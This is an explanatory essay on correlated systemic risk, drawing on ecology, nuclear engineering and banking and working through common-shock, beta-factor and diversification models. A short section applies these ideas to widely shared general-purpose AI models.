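# Correlated Systemic Risk: How Shared Dependencies Raise the Chance of Cascading Failure

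## What correlated systemic risk is

Correlated systemic risk is the chance that many parts of a system fail together for connected reasons and the system stops doing its job. Ecologists, engineers and bank regulators each developed a version of the idea, and artificial intelligence researchers have since adopted it.

Suppose ten hospitals serve a city. Each has a backup generator for blackouts, and all ten buy fuel from the same depot. Each hospital is a component, meaning a part of the system that can work or fail, and a hospital fails here when it can no longer treat its patients. The depot is a shared dependency, meaning something that several components rely on. A design, a data source or a maintenance firm could also be a shared dependency. If one hospital fails for a night, the other nine can take its patients and the city still has emergency care, but the city loses emergency care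 if eight fail on the same night. Systemic risk in this example is the chance that enough hospitals fail at once to leave the city without emergency care.

The threshold for calling a failure systemic is partly a matter of choice. The European Central Bank (ECB), in *The concept of systemic risk* (2009), noted that no definition is generally accepted. For finance, it settled on instability so widespread that the financial system works badly enough to hurt economic growth and welfare. This approach bases the threshold on how well a system serves its purpose, so a count of failed banks or hospitals without power would not be enough to show that a failure is systemic.

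### Three routes to joint failure

If the depot delivers diesel with water in it, all ten generators burn the same fuel and stall in the next blackout. This is a common-cause failure, in which one event or defect makes several components fail without any of them harming another. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) similarly defines it as multiple failures from shared root causes. A University of Idaho textbook chapter, *Common cause failures*, lists vibration, temperature, contaminants, miscalibration and improper maintenance as typical causes, and adds that the affected components are usually identical. The chapter also explains that engineers worry so much about these failures because they defeat redundancy. Bad fuel can stop all ten generators at once, so having ten gives no more protection against it than having one.

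In contagion, by contrast, one component's failure causes another's through a link between them. Suppose the fuel is fine, but one hospital's generator breaks and the hospital sends its patients to its neighbours. A neighbour without enough free beds overflows and starts turning patients away, which adds to the load on the next hospital. A chain of such failures is a cascade. It stops when it reaches components with large enough buffers. A buffer is the extra load a component can absorb before it fails, and it comes from free beds in a hospital and capital in a bank.

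In the third route, similar responses to the same information cause the failure, without a defect or a transfer of patients. Suppose a radio station reports that diesel is running short. Ten managers hear the report, and each sensibly orders a full tank that afternoon. The depot had enough for ordinary orders, but it runs out by evening, and several tanks are still empty when the blackout comes. The broadcast is itself a shared dependency, but this route deserves separate treatment from common cause because the report may have been false when it aired, and the managers' similar responses made it true.

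Financial markets have many versions of this. The ECB describes investors who cannot judge an opportunity for themselves and so copy others, and fund managers who copy because their pay or reputation depends on how they do against the rest of the market. (Its own three-way division is a little different: contagion, outside shocks that hit many institutions at once, and the unwinding of imbalances such as a lending boom. Herding comes in as one reason the imbalances build up.)

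The routes also reinforce one another. Suppose a hospital loses power and must move 60 patients, 30 to each of its two nearest neighbours. If every hospital has 40 free beds, the neighbours can take them all and no other hospital is affected. But if a bad flu season has already filled half the free beds in each hospital, without closing any of them, each neighbour receives 30 patients with room for only 20. Both must then divert patients to hospitals that are just as full. The shared shock reduced the hospitals' spare capacity, so contagion spread further. The ECB similarly notes that an economy-wide shock leaves banks more vulnerable to contagion.

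It also describes a case from the financial crisis that began in 2007, in the market where banks lend to each other overnight or for short periods. News spreads that a good part of the assets banks hold has gone bad. Each bank knows roughly how much of the damage is its own, but not how much other banks have suffered. Lenders therefore raise rates for everybody. Safe banks find the new rates too high and stop borrowing, which leaves a riskier group of borrowers, so rates rise again. Eventually banks with spare cash stop lending it, and the market freezes. A shared loss started this, and the harm that risky banks did to safe ones kept it going. Many lenders also drew the same conclusion from the same news, which surely contributed.

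Afterwards it can be very hard to tell which route caused the damage. De Bandt and Hartmann (2000), in *Systemic risk*, surveyed the empirical work on financial crises and found that it is generally difficult to design tests that clearly separate contagion from joint crises with a common cause. This matters in practice because a safeguard may work against only one route. A second fuel depot, for example, protects the city against watery diesel but not against overflowing wards.

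### Independence and correlation

Two events are independent when knowing whether one happened doesn't change the probability of the other. Suppose the generators at two of the hospitals, A and B, each fail in 10 of every 100 blackouts. If the failures are independent, B's generator fails in a tenth of blackouts whether or not A's does, so both hospitals go dark in a tenth of a tenth, or one blackout in 100. For all ten hospitals, the same multiplication gives one blackout in ten billion, a risk small enough to ignore.

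That last figure depends on the assumption of independence. Suppose the records show that both generators failed in 4 out of 100 blackouts. Each one still fails 10 times in 100, so an inspector who visits one hospital at a time will notice nothing unusual. But once A has failed, the chance that B has failed too is 4 in 10, instead of the 1 in 10 it would be if the failures were independent.

The failure correlation, written ρ (rho), puts this on a scale. Write p for the chance that either component fails, the same for both, and P for the chance that both fail together. Then

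ρ = (P − p²) / (p(1 − p)).

The numerator is the joint failure rate minus the rate expected if failures were independent. The denominator is the largest value that difference can take, so ρ is 1 when the two components always fail together and 0 when their failures are independent. For the two hospitals, ρ is (0.04 − 0.01) / 0.09, or one third. It is negative when one component's failure makes the other's less likely.

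The number carries no information about the route. Watery diesel, diverted patients and a radio report can all produce a ρ of one third.

### From food webs to reactors

The idea that connections might themselves be a source of danger comes from ecology, where for some time the accepted view was the opposite. In 1955 Robert MacArthur argued that a community with more species should be more stable because energy has several channels from resources to consumers, as Allesina recounts in *Lecture 4 Stability of large ecological communities*. Four years later another ecologist, Evelyn Hutchinson, wrongly announced that there was a formal proof that stability rises with the number of links in a food web. According to Haldane and May's *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), which later brought this line of thought to bank regulators, Hutchinson had misunderstood MacArthur's paper.

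The May of that pair is Robert May, a physicist turned ecologist who had overturned the accepted view in 1972. He imagined many species, each of which would return to its normal population after a disturbance if it lived alone. The speed of that return is the unit of measurement, so it equals 1. He then linked the species at random, with an average of m links per species. Each link was as likely to help as to harm, and the typical strength of a link was α. May asked whether the whole web would still settle down after a small disturbance.

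A large web is almost certainly stable if mα² is below 1 and almost certainly unstable if it is above 1, with a sharp transition between the two.

A species with m links receives m random pushes of size α, some up and some down. These partly cancel, so their sum grows like √m × α, more slowly than m × α. The species also tends to return to normal, with strength 1. Once √m × α exceeds 1, disturbances come back through the web faster than the species can damp them, and they grow. Squaring both sides gives the α² in May's condition. (In matrix terms, √m × α is about the largest eigenvalue of the random interactions, self-damping subtracts 1 from it, and stability requires a negative result.) With links of strength 0.3, a web with ten links per species is stable, since 10 × 0.09 = 0.9, but one with twelve is unstable, since 12 × 0.09 = 1.08. Doubling the strength of every link reduces stability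 as much as quadrupling the number of links.

It is unclear how much of this carries over to real systems, because they are not wired at random. May recognized this. With 12 species and 15 percent of the possible links in place, random webs were essentially never stable, but 35 percent were stable when the links ran only inside three separate blocks of four species. More recently, *Emergent stability in complex network dynamics* (2023) identified a class of systems for which a sufficiently large and uneven network is guaranteed to be stable, whatever the details of its parts. May's inequality is therefore not a general law about large systems. It does show that checking each part separately can't establish that the whole system is stable, since every species in his model was stable by itself.

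The sociologist Charles Perrow came to a similar worry by studying industrial accidents, starting with the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Four things went wrong, and operators could have handled any one of them alone. Three had happened before, and the fourth was the failure of a newly installed safety device. Together they produced misleading readings, and the operators made matters worse when they followed their training. Over half the core melted.

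In *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia summary of the theory, Perrow traces such accidents to two properties. One is interactive complexity, which means that parts affect each other in ways designers did not foresee and operators cannot see. The other is tight coupling, which means that processes run fast and in a fixed order, with little slack, so a failure spreads before anyone can step in. A dam is tightly coupled but simple, and people understand its failures even when they can't stop them. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so someone can fill in for an absent teacher. A nuclear plant has both properties. Perrow held that an occasional serious accident in such a system is "normal", meaning that it is built into the system, however rare.

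Shared dependencies play a small part in Perrow's theory, which lists "common-mode connections" as one of eight marks of a complex system. The theory is mainly about several different small failures that combine by chance, which is closer to contagion than to ten generators with the same bad fuel. Perrow also defined system accidents narrowly. On this account, Bhopal, Chernobyl, the *Challenger* shuttle and the *Exxon Valdez* were not system accidents, because they resulted from avoidable mistakes by designers, managers and workers.

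### Ecology for bankers

In May 2006 the US National Academies and the Federal Reserve Bank of New York brought together bankers, engineers and ecologists to discuss systemic risk. May, Levin and Sugihara described the meeting in *Ecology for bankers*, published in February 2008, seven months before the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed. They compared bank supervision, which checked one firm at a time, to the earlier practice in fisheries, where scientists had managed one species at a time for half a century. Fisheries scientists began to look at the wider ecosystem after some major fish stocks collapsed.

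Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's payment system, records every transfer between its member banks, which gives researchers better data than ecologists have. About 5,000 banks used it on an average day, but 66 of them accounted for 75 percent of the value transferred. Most banks had a handful of connections, while a few hubs had thousands, and large banks were linked mostly to small ones. Networks of plants and their pollinators have the same uneven structure, which seems to help those networks withstand disturbance.

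May and colleagues saw limits to the parallel. Firebreaks stop forest fires, but a financial system divided into compartments may be unable to move cash to where it is short, as happened in the bank runs before the Great Depression. A bank run can also begin because people expect one, as with the radio report described earlier, whereas expecting a storm does not change its odds. Food webs have little like this effect of expectations.

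After the crisis May wrote a second article, with Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England. Haldane and May modelled how lending losses pass from bank to bank, and used a toy portfolio example to show that each bank can become safer while the system becomes riskier. Their most important contribution to the history of the idea was to consider similarity between banks as well as the connections between them. May's 1972 inequality has no term for similarity between species. By 2011 the complaint was that banks had all diversified in the same way: they had come to rely on the same wholesale funding, hold the same kind of structured credit and manage the risks with the same value-at-risk models (standard estimates of how much a portfolio might lose).

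The two acknowledged limits to the comparison. Today's ecosystems are those that survived a very long period of evolution, while modern finance is recent and hasn't been through a similar process. Governments also interfere with selection, above all by rescuing institutions they consider too big to fail, so the result has often been "survival of the fattest". A bank is also more complicated than a species in a food web because it has both assets and liabilities, and a shock can arrive through either.

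Some readers thought this was not frank enough. In *Proposing policy by analogy is risky*, a reply in the same issue of *Nature*, the physicist Neil Johnson objected that small changes in what counts as a node or a link can turn a stable model into an unstable one. He argued that policy should therefore wait for statistical tests against real financial data. The economist Thomas Lux answered that nobody was equating banks with predators and prey. He saw the useful similarity in system-wide structure, which economists had neglected by modelling one representative bank or investor at a time. Both seem right. The analogy helped identify questions that bank supervisors had not asked, but it could not by itself determine how much capital a bank should hold.

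Palmer and Maher (2010), in *A normal accident analysis of the mortgage meltdown*, applied Perrow's theory to the crisis and concluded that only a less complex and less tightly coupled financial system would prevent a repeat. Perrow (2010) disagreed in the same volume. In *The meltdown was not an accident*, he argued that the cause was financial elites who knew what risks they were running with other people's money, but he accepted that complexity and coupling had made the consequences more extensive. They therefore disagreed more about what started the crisis than about how it spread.

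### The claim about AI

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) applies the argument to general-purpose AI models, which can write, code and answer questions across many fields. A small number of these models, most of them from the United States and China, now support applications in healthcare, finance, education and other sectors, with billions of users in total. A fault in one model can therefore appear in every application that depends on it, across several sectors at once. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) attributes the small number to the cost of building a leading model, which only well-resourced developers can afford.

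Bengio and colleagues write that such a fault can "propagate", but in the terms used here it is mostly common cause rather than contagion. A hospital's triage assistant and a bank's fraud filter that run on the same model can both go wrong on the same day without exchanging a message. Bengio and colleagues add that developers and regulators struggle to find out which applications run on a given model, and that repairs after release disrupt whatever already depends on it.

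Less obviously, models from different developers may also share vulnerabilities, because separately built systems "seem to process information in similar ways". Bengio and colleagues call this model convergence, and they word it cautiously. A plausible source is training data. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes heavy overlap between different models' training data and suggests that some models may come to learn from text that other models wrote. A hospital can protect itself against failures that come from relying on a single model by keeping another developer's model in reserve, but if the two models have converged, the reserve may fail on the same cases.

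## How a shared cause changes the odds of joint failure

A backup that fails in the same cases as the original adds little protection. Suppose a hospital keeps n generators, each of which fails in a blackout with probability p. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is pⁿ, by the same multiplication as for the ten hospitals, so the hospital can make that chance as small as it likes by adding generators.

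### The common shock

Now suppose that all the generators draw on one tank, and that in 1 blackout out of 1,000 the tank holds watery diesel. This is a common shock, a single event that fails every component at once. Write c for its probability and q for the chance that a generator fails for reasons of its own. All n generators fail if the shock comes, or if it stays away and each of them breaks down separately:

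P(all fail) = c + (1 − c)qⁿ.

With c = 0.001 and q = 0.1, the number of blackouts per million in which every generator fails is as follows.

| Generators | Separate fuel | Shared tank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 100,900 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 10,990 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 1,999 |
| 4 | 100 | 1,100 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,010 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 1,000 |

The second generator removes almost nine tenths of the risk. The fifth removes 8 percent of the remaining risk, and the next five together remove about 1 percent. The independent risk, qⁿ, equals the shared risk, c, at n = log c / log q, which is 3 here. Once the hospital has four generators, halving c, perhaps by testing the fuel, reduces the risk more than adding any number of generators. With more reliable generators, the two risks are equal at a smaller n. If q = 0.01, that happens at n = 1.5, so the shared risk is already larger with two generators.

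### The beta factor

Engineers seldom know c directly. What they usually have is a record of how often a component fails for any reason, which gives its total failure probability p. The beta-factor model asks what share of those failures comes from causes that take out the whole group. That share is β. The shared cause then strikes with probability βp, each component fails by itself with probability (1 − β)p, and for a pair

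P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)².

This is the common-shock model with c = βp. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat say it is widely used because IEC 61508, an international standard for safety systems, includes it.

Even a small β makes joint failure much more likely. With p = 0.01 and β = 0.04, both components fail together about 5 times in 10,000, five times the figure for independent failures. If each component improves tenfold, to p = 0.001, and β stays the same, the joint risk is about 41 times the independent figure. The joint risk still falls, but by much less than a designer who assumed independence would expect.

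To estimate β, an analyst counts failures and decides which of them had a shared cause. *CCF Parameter Estimations, 2020 Update* (Ma and Kvarfordt, 2022) describes how Idaho National Laboratory does this for American nuclear plants. An event counts as a common-cause failure if two or more components in the same system of the same plant failed or degraded within a limited period, from a single cause to which the rest of their group was also exposed. Failures caused by equipment outside the group don't count, which excludes one kind of contagion. Many events are ambiguous, so analysts give them fractional weights. An event that left three components degraded but not failed might be counted as 0.81 of a single failure, 0.18 of a double failure and 0.01 of a triple failure.

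Ma and Kvarfordt report that, for a typical pair of components, a shared cause disabled both in about 2 percent of failure events recorded from 1997 to 2015. A double failure counts against both components, so shared causes account for about 4 percent of each component's failures if engineers always test the two together. This share is β. In records from 1991 to 2005, the event share was twice as high, at 4 percent. Event shares vary widely around the average. The highest in the 2020 update is for travelling screens, the moving filters that keep debris out of a plant's cooling water. When extreme conditions outside clog them, the event share for a pair is 15 percent. A high share is expected because both screens stand in the same water.

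The model is less accurate for larger groups because it assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. In groups of four, a shared cause disabled exactly two components in about 1.4 percent of failure events, three in 0.4 percent and all four in 0.25 percent. Counting all of these as total failures would overstate the risk of total failure by a factor of about eight. Nuclear analysts therefore mostly use extended versions with a separate parameter for each number of failures. Even so, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission has warned that uncertainties in common-cause modelling can in some cases exaggerate the danger.

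### The variance floor and the effective number

When the user averages numbers from several components, such as forecasts or sensor readings, the size of the average's error matters more than the chance of total failure. Correlation also affects the size of that error.

Let each of n components make an error with mean zero and variance σ², and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two. (If the errors are failures, coded 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise and measured from their mean, this is the failure correlation from before.) The variance of the sum contains n variances of σ² each, and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ² each:

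Var(sum) = nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ².

The average is the sum divided by n, so its variance is this divided by n²:

Var(average) = σ²/n + (n − 1)ρσ²/n = (1 − ρ)σ²/n + ρσ².

For a positive ρ, each error can be treated as the sum of a part specific to that component, with variance (1 − ρ)σ², and a part common to all the components, with variance ρσ². The specific parts cancel as the group grows. The common part is the same in every component, so averaging leaves it untouched, and its variance, ρσ², is the variance floor. Ross, So and colleagues (2026) use the same split for AI traders in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* and call the part that shrinks "diversifiable".

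The effective number restates this as a head count. An average of m independent components would have variance σ²/m. Setting that equal to the variance above and solving for m gives

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

As n grows, m approaches 1/ρ but never exceeds it. Even a correlation of 0.05 limits a group of any size to the equivalent of 20 independent members.

At higher correlations, adding components reduces error much less. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured ρ at about 0.68 between the errors of agents that ran on the same language model. Ten such agents are equivalent to 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68) = 10 / 7.12, or about 1.4 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to 1.47. Suppose a single component's error has a standard deviation of 10 points. Averaging ten independent components would reduce that to 3.2 points.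 With ρ = 0.68, averaging ten reduces it only to 8.4, and no number of components reduces it below 8.2.

The formula does not account for a constant bias. If every thermometer in a building always reads two degrees high, the average is also two degrees high, but ρ could still be zero because the bias never varies. A large ρ also does not prove that the components share a defect, since some inputs are hard enough to defeat any component. The effective number applies to averages, so it should not be used in pⁿ as a count of independent backups. For example, ten components with ρ = 0.1 are equivalent to 5.3 independent ones for averaging. If each fails with probability 0.01, raising 0.01 to the power 5.3 puts the chance of total failure at about 3 in 100 billion, but the true chance could be more than ten million times higher.

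### Equal correlations, different tails

Keep those ten components, with p = 0.01 and ρ = 0.1. The definition of ρ fixes how often any given pair fails together:

p² + ρp(1 − p) = 0.0001 + 0.00099 = 0.00109.

It leaves open how often the other eight fail along with them.

Under a common shock, a little algebra gives ρ = c(1 − p) / (p(1 − c)). For rare failures this is nearly c/p, so ρ and β are almost the same number. Solving for c gives

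c = ρp / (1 − p + ρp) = 0.001 / 0.991 ≈ 0.00101,

and each component fails for its own reasons with probability q = 0.009. The chance that all ten break down separately is too small to matter, so total failure has the same probability as the shock, about 1 in 1,000.

The beta-binomial model (no relation to the beta factor) describes a different kind of shared trouble. Conditions vary from one trial to the next, and each trial has its own failure probability, π, which applies to every component. Given π, the components fail independently. The values of π follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. Its mean, a/(a + b), must equal p, and the correlation it produces is 1/(a + b + 1). Here that requires a + b = 9, so a = 0.09 and b = 8.91. The chance that all ten fail is a product of ten fractions:

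(0.09/9) × (1.09/10) × (2.09/11) × … × (9.09/18) ≈ 0.00000026,

or 2.6 in 10 million. That is nearly 4,000 times less likely than under the common shock, although p and ρ are identical.

Each fraction in the product is the probability that one more component has failed, given that all the earlier ones have. The first component fails with probability 1 percent in both models. Given that failure, the second has failed with probability 10.9 percent in both, because ρ fixes the figure for pairs. The models first differ at the third component, which has failed with probability 19 percent in the beta-binomial model and 93 percent in the common shock model. In the common shock model, two simultaneous failures nearly always result from the shock, which also takes down every other component. In the beta-binomial model, they mean only that conditions are probably worse than usual.

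In a million trials, the two models give these counts:

| Components failing together | Common shock | Beta-binomial |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 87,400 | 67,800 |
| At least 2 | 4,480 | 20,960 |
| At least 5 | 1,009 | 885 |
| At least 8 | 1,009 | 17 |
| All 10 | 1,009 | 0.26 |

A common shock also makes π vary between trials, but π takes only two values, 0.009 in nearly every trial and 1 when the shock occurs. In either model, the chance of total failure is the average of π¹⁰. Fixed values of p and ρ determine the averages of π and π², but they do not determine the average of π¹⁰. Because π¹⁰ is tiny unless π is close to 1 (a π of 0.5 gives about 1 in 1,000), the chance of total failure depends almost entirely on how often π gets that high.

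Two systems with the same p and ρ can have very different chances of joint failure. The chance that all ten components fail cannot exceed the chance that a given pair fails, which is 0.00109, and the common shock comes close to that limit. But the same p and ρ also fit a system whose components almost always fail in twos and never in threes. *Severe loss probabilities in portfolio credit risk models* (Babbs and Johnson, 1999) derives such limits for any number of components and applies them to 1,000 loans, each with a 5 percent chance of default and a correlation of 0.0766 between any two defaults. On average 50 loans default, with a standard deviation of about 61, compared with 7 if defaults were independent. The chance that at least 500 default can lie anywhere from 0 to 1.8 percent. The chance that all 1,000 default can be as high as 0.4 percent, which is what a common shock would produce.

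The credit models that banks were using gave a much narrower range of estimates. The three that Babbs and Johnson compared put the probability of at least 200 defaults between 3.3 and 3.4 percent, but their estimates for at least 750 differed by a factor of seven. Babbs and Johnson concluded that such estimates depend far more on the shape of distribution the modeller assumes than on the default rates and correlations fed in. They conceded that the distributions at the limits are pathological, though less extreme ones can come close to them. The concession is fair for loans, since even a deep recession leaves some borrowers able to repay, but a common shock is a realistic model for ten copies of a program with the same defect, which can all fail together.

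Frey and McNeil (2003), in *Dependent Defaults in Models of Portfolio Credit Risk*, show how a modeller can make this choice without noticing it. The standard models of the time gave each firm a hidden asset value and counted the firm as in default when that value fell below a threshold. These values followed a joint bell curve with some set of correlations. The alternative is a joint t distribution, in which one extra random number, the same for all firms, magnifies or shrinks their swings together. The correlations between asset values are the same in both versions, although the correlations between defaults can differ. The second version tends to give many more joint defaults, because a year of magnified swings pushes many firms below their thresholds at once. The later literature has changed little on this point. *Robust Bernoulli mixture models for credit portfolio risk* (2024) says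 that models built on the bell curve typically underestimate how strongly extreme asset returns go together.

### Estimating the tail from ordinary records

The data needed to tell these models apart rarely exist. Suppose an engineer tests the ten components together every month for ten years, for 120 trials in total. The chance that the records contain no joint failure is 8 percent under the beta-binomial model and 58 percent under the common-shock model. The common-shock system will therefore usually have the cleaner record, even though its risk of total failure is far greater. The shock itself would not appear in 89 percent of such ten-year records, and the engineer would need about 250 years of monthly tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once.

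Pooling the records of many similar systems gives analysts more joint failures to count, but the numbers remain small. Ma and Kvarfordt's figures for American reactors from 1997 to 2020 add up to 69 complete common-cause failures, in which a shared cause fully disabled every component in a group. The rate fell over that period from five a year to one every two years, which is good for safety but gives analysts fewer new events to study. For the failure of motor-driven pumps to start, one of the better-documented categories, 15 years of records held about 340 independent failures and 4 common-cause events. The resulting event share for a pair is 1.1 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 0.17 to 2.6 percent, a fifteenfold range.

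Other categories have no events at all, so the estimate falls back on a generic starting value drawn from all kinds of equipment. This happened to one type of turbine-driven feedwater pump after a correction in the 2020 update. An earlier version had estimated the pump's risk from plants that mostly had only one, and a single pump cannot take part in a joint failure. When the analysts kept only the five plants with two or more, no relevant failures to start remained, and the estimated event share rose from 0.6 percent to the generic value of 2 percent.

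Sparse data on common cause failures is an old problem. Kelly and Hemphill (1988), in *Estimation Techniques for Common Cause Failure Events*, compared the beta factor with rival methods on simulated data designed to be as sparse as real records. The shortage is worse for banks. Babbs and Johnson note that banks commonly set their capital by the loss they expect to exceed in only 0.1 or 0.05 percent of cases. On yearly figures, such a loss is expected once in 1,000 or 2,000 years, and direct evidence about it is practically unavailable.

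More data do not improve an estimate of joint failure if they all come from calm periods. Suppose that 1 month in 100 brings an extreme heatwave, and that each of ten generators fails its test with probability 0.005 in an ordinary month and 0.5 in a heatwave month. Within either kind of month, the failures are independent. An engineer with records only from ordinary months would find a failure correlation of zero, which is correct for those months, and would put the chance of total failure at about 1 in 10²³. Over all months, the correlation is about 0.25, and all ten fail together in roughly 1 month out of 100,000. More than half of all five-year records would contain no heatwave, and adding more ordinary months would only make the engineer more confident that the correlation is zero.

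*Quantifying the Impact of Leveraging and Diversification on Systemic Risk* (Tasca, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2013) models two banks that borrow to invest in overlapping sets of projects. It calculates how many projects each bank must hold before extra borrowing stops raising the risk that both default. This number is higher in a falling market than in a rising one, so banks that set it while the market is rising will hold too few projects when the market falls.

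A change in the information components receive can have the same effect as the heatwave. In a simulated market run by Ross and colleagues, AI traders who read neutral commentary always traded in the right direction. When they all read the same misleading commentary, it affected them all, and many traded the wrong way. Because the neutral runs contained no wrong-way trades, nobody could have used them to estimate the correlation between the traders' errors.

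## When safer components make a riskier system

Making each component safer can make the components correlated. A bank that diversifies is less likely to fail, but if all banks diversify in the same way, they end up with the same portfolio. Haldane and May quantify this with a toy portfolio example.

### Five banks and five assets

Take N banks and N assets whose returns are unrelated. Each asset has a small probability ε of losing so much value that a bank holding nothing else would fail. The banks can each hold a different asset, or they can all hold the same equal mix of all N. Haldane and May give these probabilities:

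| | Separate assets | Same equal mix |
|---|---|---|
| A given bank fails | ε | (Nε)ᴺ / N! |
| All N banks fail | εᴺ | (Nε)ᴺ / N! |

With N = 5 and ε = 0.01, the mix cuts each bank's risk of failure from 1 in 100 to about 2.6 in a billion. But the five banks are now identical and survive or fail together, so the risk that all five fail is also about 2.6 in a billion, up 26-fold from 1 in 10 billion. For ten banks, the increase would be about 2,756-fold.

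Haldane and May do not state a loss distribution, but their formula fits a uniform one. Each asset ends the period with a value between 0 and 1, all values being equally likely, and a bank fails if its holdings are worth less than ε. A bank with the equal mix therefore fails if the average of the five values is below 0.01, or in other words if their sum is below 0.05. The probability of that is 0.05⁵/5!, the volume of a small corner of a five-dimensional cube. (The formula holds as long as Nε is at most 1.)

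Under this distribution, diversifying greatly reduces a bank's risk of failure. An asset can't be worth less than nothing, so the mix can fail only if all five assets fall below 0.05 in the same period. If four are worthless, the mix still survives as long as the fifth is worth at least 0.05.

### How bad must a joint failure be?

The 26-fold increase starts from a tiny number. In exchange, the five banks have removed a nearly 5 percent chance that at least one of them fails. Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how much worse it is to lose several banks together than one at a time.

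Suppose k simultaneous failures cost kˢ. Five simultaneous failures then cost 5 times as much as one failure if s = 1, and 25 times as much if s = 2. The expected cost of the identical banks is 2.6 × 10⁻⁹ × 5ˢ per period. For the separate banks, it is the sum of kˢ over every possible number of failures, weighted by the binomial probabilities. At s = 1, the expected cost per period is 0.05 for the separate banks and about 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ for the identical ones.

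The two costs become equal only when s reaches about 17.4. At that exponent, two failures cost about 170,000 times as much as one, and five cost more than a trillion times as much. The threshold is so high partly because a high exponent also raises the cost of double and triple failures, which only the separate banks can have. But a different cost rule gives much the same result. If each failure costs 1 and only the collapse of all five carries an extra penalty, the collapse must cost about 20 million times as much as a single failure before separate assets become cheaper.

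The example proves that making every bank safer can make total collapse more likely, but it does not justify forcing banks to differ. Given the numbers it uses, a regulator should usually prefer the identical banks.

### Heavy tails and the regulator's dilemma

Beale, Rand and colleagues, including May, studied the same choice with a much harsher loss distribution in *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (2011). They drew losses from a Student t distribution with 1.5 degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with infinite variance and heavy tails, which make extreme losses far more common than under a normal curve. They set the failure threshold so that a bank with a single asset would fail 10 percent of the time.

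They also allowed every arrangement between the two extremes and described them with two measures. The distance D is the average difference between two banks' portfolios. It is 0 if all banks hold the same mix and 1 if no two banks have an asset in common. The imbalance G measures how far the banks' combined holdings are from an equal split across the assets. In Haldane and May's example, G is 0 in both arrangements, while D falls from 1 to 0.

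At s = 1, the cheapest arrangement has D = 0 and G = 0. Joint failures carry no extra cost, so the expected cost is the sum of the banks' individual risks, and the equal mix minimises each of those. As s rises above 1, the cheapest arrangement has a larger D, and the banks' portfolios are no longer identical. Beale and colleagues call this "diverse diversification" because each bank still spreads its risk, but differently from the others. The dilemma in their title is that each bank would like to hold the equal mix, while the regulator would like the banks to differ.

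Heavy tails bring the threshold down from 17 because they make diversification much less effective. Suppose the chance of a loss larger than x is proportional to x⁻¹·⁵, as it is far out in the tail of this t distribution. When the average loss on five assets exceeds x, it is usually because one of them has lost more than 5x. Each asset is 5⁻¹·⁵, or 0.09, times as likely to lose more than 5x as to lose more than x, so the mix of five fails about 5 × 0.09 = 0.45 times as often as a single asset. If a single asset fails 1 time in 100, the mix fails about 1 time in 220, compared with 2.6 in a billion for uniform losses. When the mix fails, all five banks fail. With these numbers, separate assets cost less than the equal mix once s passes about 1.5, the point at which five joint failures cost about 11 times as much as one.

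This approximation is for rare failures, so it does not match the 10 percent setting exactly. But the shape of the tail matters more than the failure rate. With uniform losses and ε = 0.1, the threshold would still be about 8.

A tail with 1.5 degrees of freedom is a severe assumption. Kobayashi (2013), in *Network versus portfolio structure in financial systems*, repeated the comparison with other tails, again assuming that joint failures cost more than separate ones. With 1 degree of freedom, separate assets are always better, because the average of several losses has the same distribution as one loss and diversification does nothing for a bank. With 3 degrees of freedom, separate assets are better for systems of fewer than 30 banks. With normal losses, the identical mix is better for systems of more than four banks.

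The simulations above treat banks as isolated, but Kobayashi also found that lending between banks can make identical portfolios the better choice. When five banks with normally distributed returns lent to each other, so that one failure could bring down others, the lowest-cost portfolios became more alike. With all five connected, they were identical (D = 0). This is because tightly linked banks behave like one large bank, which should diversify fully. Differences between portfolios are most useful when one bank can fail without bringing down the rest.

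### Why each bank prefers the common portfolio

Wagner (2010), in *Diversification at financial institutions and systemic crises*, had found the same tension in a model with two banks. Cadenas, Gzyl and Park (2020), in *How dark is the dark side of diversification?*, worked out the probabilities for every degree of mixing. Returns are again uniform, so the equal mix is Haldane and May's formula with N = 2, but each bank can now put any share of its money into the other's asset. With ε = 0.01, their formulas give these failures per 10,000 periods:

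| Share in the other bank's asset | A given bank fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1 |
| A quarter | 2.67 | 1.33 |
| Half | 2 | 2 |

The equal mix doubles the number of joint failures because it turns some single failures into double ones. If one asset collapses while the other does moderately badly, their average may be too low for either bank to survive. This happens in about 1 of every 200 cases in which exactly one bank would have failed without the mix, and both banks survive in the other 199.

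Most of the safety comes from the first quarter. Let a single failure cost 1 and a double failure cost C. The equal mix minimizes the expected cost only if C is 2 or less, meaning that losing both banks together is no worse than losing them separately. If C = 10, the best share is a quarter, and if C = 100, it is about 9 percent. This fits Wagner's general conclusions that full diversification stops being desirable once a systemic crisis has extra costs, and that the best degree of diversification may be arbitrarily low. Haldane and May's example does not show this because it compares only the extremes. Even with uniform losses, some difference between banks is much easier to justify than complete separation.

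But a bank that cares only about its own survival will go past a quarter. Suppose both banks are at a quarter and bank A moves to half. A's failures fall from 2.67 to 2 per 10,000 periods. Bank B fails as often as before, but joint failures rise from 1.33 to 1.67, so 62 percent of B's failures now coincide with A's, up from half. The move raises the total expected cost if a joint failure costs more than four times as much as a single one. A gets all the benefit of its extra safety, while much of the cost of a joint failure falls on B and on borrowers who can no longer find a lender. B has the same reason to move, so both banks end up with the equal mix.

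Other incentives have the same effect. Wagner (2009), in *Efficient Asset Allocations in the Banking Sector and Financial Regulation*, summarizes work by Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer in which limited liability spares a bank's owners the costs of a joint failure. In some of their models, banks want to fail at the same time because a regulator who might let one bank fail will rescue many.

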